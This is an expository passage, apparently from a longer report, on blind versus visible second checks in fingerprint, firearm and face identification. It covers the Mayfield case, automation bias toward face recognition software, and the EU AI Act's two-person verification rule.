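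When MASAI's final results appeared, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that others are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. The UK trial is EDITH, which the government announced in February 2025 with plans to include nearly 700,000 women. That would be enough for three groups of the size calculated above, if the trial randomises both whether a service uses AI and what radiologists see.

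## Fingerprint and firearm verification

Crime laboratories seldom learn which of their conclusions were wrong, whereas a screening programme can trace interval cancers and learn later which of its normal results were wrong. If two examiners wrongly agree that a fingerprint came from a suspect, nothing in the laboratory's routine exposes the mistake, and a court may hear about their agreement as evidence. Most of what researchers know about forensic verification therefore comes from tests in which they know the true source of each print or bullet.

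### What the verifier sees

Fingerprint examiners call their method ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (US Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how the FBI Laboratory applied it.

In the analysis, an examiner studies the latent print, the partial and often smudged mark from the crime scene, before looking at any known prints. She traces the ridges, notes where they end or split, looks for signs of pressure or smearing, and decides whether the mark has enough reliable detail to use. In the comparison, she puts the mark beside a known print and follows the ridges in both. In the evaluation, she declares an identification (same source) or an exclusion (different sources), or calls the comparison inconclusive. The FBI sets no minimum number of matching features, and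 she needs fewer of them when the mark is clearer.

A second examiner then verifies the result by repeating the three steps. The FBI defines even ordinary, non-blind verification as an "independent" application of the method, although the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion from the start.

| | Ordinary verification | Blind verification |
|---|---|---|
| First examiner's conclusion | Known | Hidden |
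| Material | The first examiner's documentation, plus unmarked photographs of both prints | Unmarked photographs, with no screen images from a database search |
| Verifier | Any qualified examiner whom a supervisor picks | An examiner whom a supervisor picks from a different team |
| Cases | Every identification | Mainly cases with a conclusion on only one latent print, whatever that conclusion was |

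In ordinary verification, the second examiner also knows which finger to look at. That saves time, but she starts her search where the first examiner thought he saw a match.

### The Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators near the site, and the FBI attributed a fingerprint on the bag to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested him in May as a material witness. About two weeks later, the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The FBI examined Daoud's prints, withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

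Three experienced FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert had attributed the print to Mayfield. At the time, the FBI verified only identifications, so every verifier knew what the first examiner had concluded. The first examiner could choose the verifier and discuss the case with them. If a verifier declined to confirm, a supervisor could pick another and leave no record of the refusal. The Office of the Inspector General described a culture in which disagreement "was not an expected response".

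Reviewers disagreed about how much this mattered. According to the Office of the Inspector General's original 2006 report, an international panel that advised the FBI Laboratory thought that knowing the first conclusion had "tainted" the two later FBI examinations. An internal FBI team thought the verification procedures might have played a role. The Inspector General's office found too little evidence to call those procedures a cause, particularly since four experts had reached the same conclusion.

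That reason is weak, because probably none of the three later agreements with the first examiner's conclusion was blind. A court-appointed expert would presumably have heard what the FBI concluded. When people already know the first conclusion, their agreement could be the result of copying it.

A shared error would also produce the same result, and there are signs of one. The examiners counted 15 points of agreement between the two prints, so the prints did look alike. The inspectors also blamed circular reasoning, in which an examiner who has seen the known print starts to find its features in the blurred latent. A blind verifier can make the same mistake, since she too has Mayfield's print in front of her. The case shows that visible verification can fail badly, but not that a blind verifier would have dissented. The error was corrected when the Spanish police found a better candidate.

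The inspectors recommended blind verification anyway. They also recommended that examiners record a latent print's features before comparing it with another print, which addresses the circular reasoning directly. The FBI adopted this rule. Examiners must now use a second photograph to mark any features they notice only during the comparison, so a reviewer can tell which features they found before seeing a suspect's print.

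### Candidates from a database search

The FBI had no suspect when it received the Madrid print, and its examiners found Mayfield through a computer search. The examiner marks features on the latent print, and a program scores stored prints against them and lists the 10 or 20 closest. By 2011 the FBI's criminal file alone held the prints of more than 67 million people.

The list of candidates from a computer search is a first decision made by an algorithm. A verifier who learns that the program picked out this person has a reason to expect a match, so the FBI gives its blind verifiers photographs instead of screen images from the search.

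Hiding the list doesn't change how the program chose the candidates. The program searches millions of prints for the most similar ones, so if the true source isn't in the database, the examiner sees the other people's prints that are most likely to mislead her. The website Forensic Resources quotes the 2006 report's warning about the "elevated danger of encountering a close non-match" in these searches. A close non-match is hard for both examiners to judge, even when the second check is blind.

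Searches also often miss the right person. In a programme that planted test prints among a laboratory's ordinary cases, the correct source appeared among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. An examiner who assumes that the list includes the right person will therefore often be mistaken.

Firearm laboratories use a similar system, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network, which compares images of cartridge cases and bullets from different crimes and reports possible links. Its output includes a notice that a trained examiner must confirm the lead. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) find it hard to imagine anything more suggestive.

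### What a separate examiner would catch

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee called for research on how accurate fingerprint examiners are. The FBI and the research company Noblis ran the first large test. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 were difficult pairs from different people, which the researchers found by searching the FBI's database.

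The examiners worked alone, and an average of 23 judged each pair. For every error, the researchers could look up the other examiners' conclusions, which amount to blind second checks.

Examiners declared a false match in six of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people (0.1%). Five examiners made these six errors, and no two made the same one. A later paper, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), lists 143 decisions by other examiners on the same six pairs. Those examiners excluded the pair 116 times, called it inconclusive 27 times and never declared a match, so any of them would have disputed the error in a blind second check.

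These six errors, though, don't look like the one in the Mayfield case in 2004, when the FBI's examiners were unanimous. On five of the six pairs, a large majority of examiners reached the right answer, and the examiner who erred considered the comparison difficult in only two cases. These were individual lapses, the kind of mistake a separate examiner is best placed to catch. A test with only six false matches could easily contain no pair that several examiners would get wrong.

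The low rate is also per comparison. Suppose an examiner works through 20 candidates from a search, none of them the true source and all as confusing as the pairs in the study. Her chance of declaring at least one false match is about 3%. Most candidates on a real list are easier to rule out, so this is an overestimate, but it shows why a match from a search is worth checking again.

False exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly decides that two prints from the same finger have different sources, were far more common. They occurred in 7.5% of comparisons of same-source prints, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. The rate was 5.3% across all the same-source pairs that examiners received, including those with a latent print they judged unusable. If errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated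 that this happens 0.85% of the time, about three times as often, because some pairs are more misleading than others.

For the 2012 paper, 72 of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again about seven months later, without being told that the pairs were repeats. They were given 226 of their own false exclusions and repeated 68 (30%). Another examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. A colleague is a better check than the same examiner on another day, partly because a few error-prone people make many of the false exclusions, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to make fewer of them.

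A second examiner can contradict a false exclusion without identifying the correct match. When the examiners changed their minds about their own false exclusions, they declared the correct match 47 times, but called the pair inconclusive 97 times and judged the latent print unusable 14 times. If second examiners behave similarly, most of the 81% would be contradictions that don't identify the match. Whether the laboratory then reaches the right answer depends on how it settles the dispute.

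Blind examiners also dispute correct matches. In the 2012 data, a second examiner agreed with an identification 85% of the time when the first had rated the comparison medium or easier, but only 55% of the time when the first had rated it difficult. Nearly all these identifications were correct, so a blind check would have needlessly disputed almost half of the difficult ones. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the variation between examiners to unstated individual thresholds, called criteria in signal detection theory, so two examiners can see the same ridges and reach different decisions.

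Participants in these studies did not see each other's conclusions. The studies therefore measure the errors that blind verification could catch, but not how many of those errors a verifier who knows the first examiner's conclusion would miss.

### Laboratories that verify only identifications

The professional guidelines that Ulery and colleagues cited in 2011 required a second examiner for identifications and made verification optional for exclusions and inconclusive results. The FBI followed the same rule for its ordinary checks. The policy fits the profession's priorities, since a false match can help convict an innocent person. It also saves work, because examiners make many exclusions. One search with 20 candidates yields at least 19 exclusions if the examiner works through the list.

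Verifying only identifications leaves the more common error, false exclusions, unchecked. At the rates in the 2011 study, 1,000 same-source pairs would produce about 53 false exclusions, and a laboratory with this policy would report all of them. If second examiners blindly verified every exclusion, about eight or nine of those errors would go undisputed. A false exclusion can free a guilty suspect or send investigators after somebody else.

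The policy also prevents blinding because the arrival of a case reveals the first decision, as it does in breast screening when only potential recalls get a second reading. Ulery and colleagues conclude that a truly blind check needs cases with a mixture of first conclusions.

An FBI team proposed using decoys to give verifiers a mix of matches and non-matches. Each blind package would have included a decoy latent print and a decoy known print, and up to 10% of packages would have contained challenging pairs that did not match. Examiners who tried to make convincing decoys found it slow and difficult. The FBI instead chose to blind-verify cases in which the first examiner had reached a conclusion about only one latent print, including exclusions and inconclusive results, so verifiers regularly receive real cases that are not matches. Examiners told the inspectors that they couldn't guess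 the first conclusion from the package.

Single identifications receive both an ordinary check and a blind one. This makes sense because a single print lacks the support that several prints from a scene give one another when they match the same person. By 2012, some agencies used blind verification alongside ordinary verification and others used it instead, but most verifiers still knew the first conclusion, according to Ulery and colleagues.

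### When examiners see an earlier conclusion

*Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, 2009) tested whether an earlier conclusion sways a verifier. In the study, 43 fingerprint specialists examined the same six comparisons. Fifteen saw only the prints. Twelve also received a worksheet of conclusions, supposedly from a competent examiner. Sixteen received a worksheet they believed came from an internationally recognised expert, along with a copy of an official report. Eighty-six medical students were also tested under these three conditions.

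The earlier conclusions affected both specialists and students, but they affected students more. The specialists became more reluctant to declare a match, rather than simply following the earlier conclusions. Specialists who had seen an earlier conclusion made 4 errors, compared with 46 by the students.

The error counts are easy to overinterpret because there were twice as many students as specialists, and the students had no training. The comparison shows that expertise protects people from error. It does not show that specialists do better when they see an earlier conclusion than when they don't. The shift in caution is the more interesting result. A verifier who knows that a colleague has declared a match also knows that her signature will appear beside his, and examiners regard a false match as the worst mistake they can make. Some may respond by demanding more evidence, which would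 help them catch false matches but also lead to their declining to confirm some true ones.

These specialists were judging prints for researchers, so they had no colleague to offend by disagreeing. The results were different in casework. Mattijssen and colleagues studied Dutch firearm casework, and according to Scurich and Albright, theirs is the only study to measure how blinding affects verification in that field. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. The gap was wider when the first examiner had the higher professional status of the two, for example permission to testify in court.

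For example, if verifiers who knew the conclusion disagreed in 2 cases out of 100, a fivefold increase in the odds would mean that blind verifiers disagreed in about 9. This effect is much larger than in English breast screening, where hiding the first reader's decision to recall a patient multiplied the odds of a dispute by only about 1.3. Screening readers routinely disagree and work through cases quickly, while a firearm examiner who disputes a colleague's match raises an objection that both will remember.

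The effect of status suggests that reviewers defer to senior examiners, though senior examiners may also be right more often. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody knows which bullets came from which guns. The additional disagreements must have included both caught errors and needless disputes, in unknown proportions.

### "Worse than ineffective"

Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon visible verification, which they call "worse than ineffective". They start with a proficiency test that the company Collaborative Testing Services sent to firearm examiners in 2023. Examiners had to decide whether each of four bullets came from the same gun as a known bullet. None did, and one came from an obviously different type of gun. For the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches. One examiner who made this error reported that a qualified colleague, who knew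 the conclusions, had checked them and agreed without discussion.

If a blind second examiner had an average chance of making the same mistake, she would confirm a false match about 19% of the time. Under the formula for a second checker who sometimes adopts the first answer, an examiner who adopted the first conclusion in half of cases would confirm it about 60% of the time. The 19% figure is probably too low, because the company's bullets varied from kit to kit, even when they came from the same gun, and two examiners with the same misleading bullets would make the same mistake more often.

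Error rates were far lower in other tests. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners working without a second examiner made false matches in an estimated 0.66% of bullet comparisons and 0.93% of cartridge-case comparisons. About four in five made no false match or false exclusion, so a randomly chosen blind verifier would usually be someone who rarely makes such errors. Scurich and Albright doubt that the low error rates from such studies reflect real casework. They are also cautious about the 2023 result, because nobody knows how the difficulty of that test compares with that of ordinary cases.

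In 2024, a committee of the firearm examiners' professional association gave a different explanation for the 2023 errors. It reported that some participants had assumed one of the bullets must match. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and guessed, or had taken a lack of clear differences as proof of a match. A blind verifier could make the same mistakes, so blinding alone may not fix the problem, but that is not a reason to show the verifier the first examiner's answer.

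Scurich and Albright call visible verification "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it gives the impression that several examiners reached the conclusion independently. They are right about this, because a juror who hears that two experts agreed will probably count two opinions, even though the second may have added little to the first. A laboratory could avoid the false impression without changing its procedure by reporting that the second examiner knew the first conclusion. As a claim about errors, the phrase is too strong. In the earlier worked example, a verifier who adopted the first answer half the time still caught 20 of the 50 errors, which is better than having no verifier.

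### Blind checks in working laboratories

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind verification of firearm cases in November 2015. A second examiner there normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In a blind verification the laboratory hides them, and a manager compares the results once both examiners have finished. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports 40 completed blind verifications by the end of 2018. In eight, the examiners reached different conclusions and had to consult. They agreed after discussion every time, so none of the eight became a "conflict", which at Houston requires a third examiner to analyse the evidence independently.

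One disagreement in five is a lot for a step that many laboratories treat as confirmation. With only 40 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. Hundl and colleagues give no disagreement rate for Houston's ordinary verifications, so the effect of the masking is unknown. They also don't report which examiner gave way in the eight consultations, or who was right. The verifiers knew the check was blind and may have taken extra care.

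Houston's quality staff also plant fake cases with known answers among the real ones, which lets them check which examiner is right. Examiners usually don't notice, although one firearm examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory completed all 25 of its planted firearm cases satisfactorily, so there were no errors for a second examiner to catch. Measuring how well verification catches errors would take harder planted cases, or many more of them.

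For six months, the fingerprint branch of the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory blind-verified every comparison conclusion in live casework, including exclusions. *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) describes the procedure. The second examiner received only the latent prints and the known prints, but could ask for information that bears on the comparison, such as the surface on which the print was found. The laboratory withheld the first examiner's marks and conclusions, whether the known prints came from a database search, and whose they were (the victim's, for example). The two examiners then compared conclusions, and the branch recorded every difference.

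The trial was meant to measure how often blind and ordinary verification led to conflicts and how long each took. A laboratory would need these figures to choose between the two methods, but Wortman's conference abstract does not include them.

### Settling forensic disagreements

When an FBI verifier disagrees with the first examiner, whether or not the check was blind, the two first discuss the case and try to agree. If they can't, their unit chief has each write a detailed ridge-by-ridge analysis, and they exchange these. A third examiner may then study both analyses and meet with the two examiners, with the unit chief as mediator. Disputes that remain unresolved go up the management chain, and the most difficult go to a board that advises the head of the laboratory.

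The Office of the Inspector General had instead recommended that new examiners take over a disputed case from the beginning, because in a discussion one examiner might be "talked into" agreeing with the other. The concern is reasonable, since both examiners know both answers once they start talking, and the status that made Dutch verifiers defer can influence them too. A new examiner who knew neither conclusion would avoid this problem.

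Unlike a third vote, discussion lets an examiner point out a ridge that a colleague misread, which the colleague can then check. The laboratory also keeps a record of what each examiner concluded before they talked. The FBI's managers told the inspectors that they do not treat disagreements as errors, and every examiner the inspectors interviewed had been involved in at least a few. The FBI requires a blind verification of any identification reached after a disagreement.

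When FBI examiners settle a disagreement, the report to the agency that submitted the evidence gives only the final conclusion, and the record of the disagreement stays in the case file. A defence lawyer who wants to know whether either examiner originally called a print inconclusive has to ask for that file.

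## Face identification by examiners and algorithms

Police forces, passport offices and banks often need to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Facial examiners compare the photographs by eye for court cases. Face recognition software compares them in seconds. It turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, calculates a similarity score from the two lists and reports a match if the score passes a threshold.

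A service can combine a person and the software by fusion or by visible review. In fusion, the two compare the photographs separately, and a fixed calculation such as an average combines their answers, so nobody has to settle disagreements. In visible review, the person sees the software's answer before deciding.

### Averaging an examiner and an algorithm

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of combining separate judgments, using 184 people and four algorithms. The participants included facial examiners, who make slow, detailed comparisons that can support a prosecution, and facial reviewers, who make quicker ones to generate leads. The study also tested super-recognisers, who have an unusual talent for faces but no training. Fingerprint examiners and students served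 as control groups.

Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing one person and 8 showing two different people. The researchers had picked difficult pairs. All the groups except the students had three months and could use image software. They rated each pair from +3 (the evidence strongly supports the same person) to −3 (it strongly supports different people).

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a judge rates a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and always rating the same-person pair higher gives 1. The 20 pairs allow 96 such comparisons (12 × 8), so an AUC of 0.93 means getting about 89 of them right.

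| Judge | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Weaker algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Stronger algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

Individuals varied widely. Each specialist group included somebody who scored below the median student, while 35% of the examiners beat the best algorithm.

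To fuse a person with an algorithm, the researchers rescaled the algorithm's scores to the range of the human ratings and took the average for each pair. A small invented example shows how this can help:

| Photographs | Examiner | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, same person | +2 | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| Pair B, same person | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Pair C, different people | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
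| Pair D, different people | −3 | +1 | −1 |

The examiner wrongly rates pair C above pair B, and the algorithm wrongly rates pair D above pair A. Each gets three of the four comparisons right, an AUC of 0.75. The averages rank both same-person pairs highest, an AUC of 1, because the examiner and the algorithm made mistakes on different pairs. If the examiner had seen the algorithm's scores and adopted them, the average would have repeated the algorithm's mistake.

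In the real test, averaging one examiner's judgments with the best algorithm's gave a median AUC of 1.0. Averaging two examiners was less accurate, and it took four to reach the same median. Averaging an examiner with the 2016 algorithm or the weaker 2017 one worked about as well as adding a second examiner. Adding the 2015 algorithm did not improve accuracy.

The perfect score calls for caution. The best algorithm alone was only about four comparisons short of it, and Phillips and colleagues identified that algorithm using the same 20 pairs. They chose the pairs because people or older algorithms had found them difficult, and eight came from a set on which the algorithms of 2006 had always failed. None were chosen for being hard for the 2017 algorithms, so the test may overstate those algorithms' accuracy and make their mistakes look more different from human ones than they are. The AUC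 also measures only the order of the ratings, whereas a laboratory would have to choose a cut-off for the average before knowing any answers.

### When a weaker partner helps

Signal detection theory gives a rough rule for when an equal average beats the better judge alone. Let d1 be the stronger judge's ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, measured as the distance between the centres of the two bell curves in standard deviations. Let d2 be the weaker judge's. If their errors are independent and their ratings have the same spread, the ability of the average is

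(d1 + d2) / √2.

Adding the two judgements adds their distances, d1 and d2, but also increases the noise by a factor of √2. The summed distance divided by √2 exceeds d1 only if d2 is more than about 41% of d1.

The median examiner's AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a distance of about 2.09, and the 2015 algorithm's AUC of 0.68 to about 0.66. The algorithm had only 32% of the examiner's ability by this measure, which fits the finding that it didn't help. The rule fits the 2016 algorithm less well. At 48% of the median examiner's ability, that algorithm should have helped only slightly, but it helped as much as a second examiner.

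People also use rating scales differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale while super-recognisers tended towards the confident ends. A super-recogniser's +3 would outweigh an examiner's −2 in a simple average, even if the examiner were more often right. A laboratory could correct for this by weighting each person's ratings by their past accuracy, but would need test results for everyone.

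### Discussing a comparison or averaging it

Facial examiners commonly review one another's comparisons to reach a consensus, which raises the question of whether discussion improves accuracy more than mathematically combining their separate judgments. Dowsett and Burton (2015) found that pairs of people who worked together matched faces more accurately than individuals. However, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) report in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that the better member's accuracy limited what the pair could achieve.

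Jeckeln and colleagues (2018) studied both methods in *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification*. In a "non-social" crowd, people never confer, and a researcher averages their answers. Phillips and colleagues cite this work as evidence that combining judgements made in isolation brings solid gains in accuracy, as does collaboration. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite it for the stronger claim that the averaged judgements of many observers are more accurate than those of the best individuals.

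For two people, the expected difference between averaging and discussion is small. Suppose one is right on 85% of pairs and the other on 70%, and their errors are independent. If they discuss each pair and always settle on the better judge's answer, they get 85% right. By the formula above, averaging their ratings would get about 86.5%. Averaging also requires no meeting, and nobody has to know which of them is better. But discussion can bring out a scar or an ear shape that one of them overlooked.

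### How people and algorithms compare now

The algorithms that Phillips and colleagues tested date from 2015 to 2017, and newer ones are much better. Many of the leading systems are now more than 99.9% accurate on standard sets of high-quality images, according to US National Institute of Standards and Technology test data cited in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024).

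Research systems also do very well on tests designed to be hard for people. One was right on 78 of the 80 pairs in a standard test on which the average person scores about 76%. The same system made no mistakes on the pairs used in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), where participants got 65% right after looking for two to ten seconds. Another system made no mistakes on 160 pairs in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024).

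The people in these comparisons were members of the public taking part online. A trained examiner with several days and a full set of tools would do much better, so the results don't show how far the best software has moved ahead of the best people. The software also still makes mistakes with identical twins, and some of its errors would be obvious to a person, such as matching two people who appear to be of different sexes.

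Combining a person's judgments with a system's adds less accuracy as the system improves. For example, if a person is right on 75.8% of pairs and a system on 97.6%, with independent errors, an equal average would be right on about 97.1%, slightly worse than the system alone. The person has about 35% of the system's ability, and an equal average beats the system only when that figure is above 41%. The best weighting gives the system nearly three times the person's weight, but it would raise accuracy only to about 98.2%.

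Even that assumes people and software err independently. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between people's similarity ratings and the software's scores for photographs of the same person, so the two partly agree about which faces are confusing. The case for fusion is therefore strongest when the human judge is highly skilled and tends to find different pairs difficult than the software does.

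### People who see the algorithm's answer

Howard and colleagues measured how seeing a prior decision affects face matching. They gave 376 paid volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, plus two pairs of celebrities to check that people understood the task. One group saw only the faces. The other groups also saw a label above each pair, "same person" or "different people", supposedly the decision of a computer or another person. The researchers assigned the labels so that each pair carried each label for half of these volunteers, regardless of the right answer.

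| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | All pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

The labels changed the volunteers' criterion, the amount of similarity they needed before saying "same", but didn't measurably change their ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. This answers a question that the dermatopathology trial left open, at least for ordinary people looking at faces. It also counts against an earlier explanation, suggested in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), that labels drew attention away from the faces. Wrong labels lowered accuracy in that paper's three experiments.

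Labels said to come from a person and labels said to come from a computer moved the volunteers' answers by almost the same amount, even though 18% of the volunteers said before the test that they did not trust other people to identify a face, compared with 8% for computers.

The effect was small compared with the one in Dratsch's mammography experiment. By the formula used earlier, *a* is only about 0.07 for a wrong "same" label and 0.06 for a wrong "different" label. One likely reason is that the labels were right only half the time, so the volunteers had no run of correct answers to build trust. Task difficulty also matters. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the software's decision had more influence when the faces wore surgical masks.

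Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which people recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with a face recognition system's decision on the screen. A control group had no help in either half. The system's decisions came from a real algorithm, except that the researchers changed a few close calls into errors to see whether people would catch them. When the system was right more than 90% of the time, its help made people more accurate, but on average they did worse than the system alone.

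| Experiment | People alone | People who saw the system's answer | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock (first two experiments) | 75.8% | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues (2024) | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

In the first row, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, and the average person with its help made between 12 and 13. At most two of these can come from accepting the system's errors, so the average person must have rejected at least ten correct answers. People also often accepted the system's errors, even in an experiment where the researchers planted errors only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help.

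Participants usually knew how accurate the system was. In the 2024 study, Carragher and colleagues told 160 people that it was right 95% of the time. Before using it, 127 of them predicted that they would score below 95% with its help, although accepting every answer would have guaranteed that score. People who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for those who did not. A few people reached 100%, so they corrected the system's errors without adding their own.

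The average results don't prove that human review is pointless, since a reviewer has to disagree sometimes to catch errors. But reviewers make the final decisions worse if they disagree with the system more often than it errs, and mostly when it is right. According to Mueller and colleagues, *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, compared the 2022 data with statistical models of teamwork and found that the results resembled some of the least efficient models.

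### Verdicts, scores and rare impostors

In most laboratory tests, half the face pairs show two different people, but few travellers carry someone else's passport. People miss more impostors when impostors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when these made up 10% of the test, and a quarter when they made up half.

Mueller and colleagues therefore made 10% of the pairs mismatches in their own test, with a system that was always right. Some participants saw only its verdict, and others saw its similarity score. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody reached 100%. Participants who saw scores changed their confidence ratings less when a score was close to the threshold, while those who saw verdicts changed theirs by the same amount on every pair.

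People who saw only verdicts also leaned more towards answering "match" than people who saw similarity scores. The verdicts may not have caused this, since a separate group of 111 people who saw no algorithm output leaned about as far. More likely, the scores reduced a bias that came from seeing so many matching pairs. Either way, a similarity score seems more useful to a reviewer than a verdict alone.

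The rarity of impostors causes a different problem for officers who check travellers rejected by passport gates. The European border agency Frontex requires gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. If 10,000 people, ten of them impostors, used gates that only just met these limits, the gates would send about 500 genuine travellers and all ten impostors to an officer, so about 98% of the rejections would be false alarms. Howard and colleagues warn that officers in this position may get into the habit of explaining rejections away.

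### Lists of candidates

Searching a database gives the reviewer several lookalikes to choose from, as with fingerprint candidate lists. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave participants lists from commercial software that had searched real passport photographs. Each list held the eight faces most similar to the person being searched for. Participants picked the right face on 45% of the lists that contained it and correctly rejected 45% of the lists that did not. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

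The software's scores can also mislead. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a criminal's face with three candidates that the software had supposedly found. One candidate, chosen at random, had a high confidence score, and participants rated that face as looking most like the criminal's. In a second task, they most often misidentified as the criminal whichever candidate had been randomly paired with information suggesting guilt.

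### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Paragraph 5 adds a double check for remote biometric identification, which means working out who someone is by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. An organisation may not act on the system's identification until at least two suitably competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity.

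The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exemption is wide because these fields are the most likely to use such systems, but it must have a basis in law, so an agency can't exempt itself.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.

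The text doesn't specify whether "separately" means that the two people must be blind to each other's conclusions. It most naturally means that each must carry out their own verification, so a countersignature alone would not be enough. But the exemption refers to "a separate verification by at least two natural persons", which could describe one joint check that is separate from the system's. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, supports the two-check reading, since it refers to separate verifications by different people and suggests that the system's logs could record them. Even so, someone can carry out a separate check after reading a colleague's conclusion. Blind checks would serve the rule's purpose, but the wording doesn't clearly require them.

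The text gives less support for keeping the two people blind to the system's result. They must verify the system's identification, so they would normally know what it is. The recital also allows one of them to be the person who operates the system. An organisation that wanted more independence could mix the system's match with other faces without saying which one the system had chosen, much as the FBI considered adding decoys to its fingerprint packages.

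Howard and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much a blind second check could matter. The table assumes that the system proposes a match and both people must confirm it. In the bottom row, the second person adopts the first one's answer half the time.

| What the two people see | False matches confirmed, per 1,000 | True matches confirmed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the system's answer nor each other's | 36 | 490 |
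| The system's answer but not each other's | 63 | 518 |
| The system's answer, and the second also sees the first's | 156 | 619 |

In this example, hiding the two people's answers from each other prevents more false matches than hiding the system's answer from both. It also loses more true matches, which is a drawback when the aim is to find a missing child or a wanted person. Trained examiners would confirm far more true matches than these volunteers, but as with fingerprints, false matches from a large database are close lookalikes that may fool both people.

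Fusion alone would not satisfy Article 14(5), which in effect requires both people to agree, however confident the system is. If one person rates a match +3, the other rates it −1 and the system's rescaled score is +3, the average is about +1.7, which favours a match. But the organisation is not allowed to act on it, because the second person has not confirmed the match.

The Act also names automation bias. Paragraph 4 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that over-reliance also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work, which the supplier does not control. Awareness may not be enough either, since Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed the labels even after being told to ignore them.

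Langer and colleagues think regulators could test compliance either with checklists or by measuring whether overseers detect wrong outputs. A checklist could record that two trained people signed off on each identification, but not whether the second had examined the faces. Planting false matches would test this, though Langer and colleagues warn that such studies take considerable expertise and money, and that the results may not apply to other workplaces.

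## Code reviewers and the changes, comments and AI output they see

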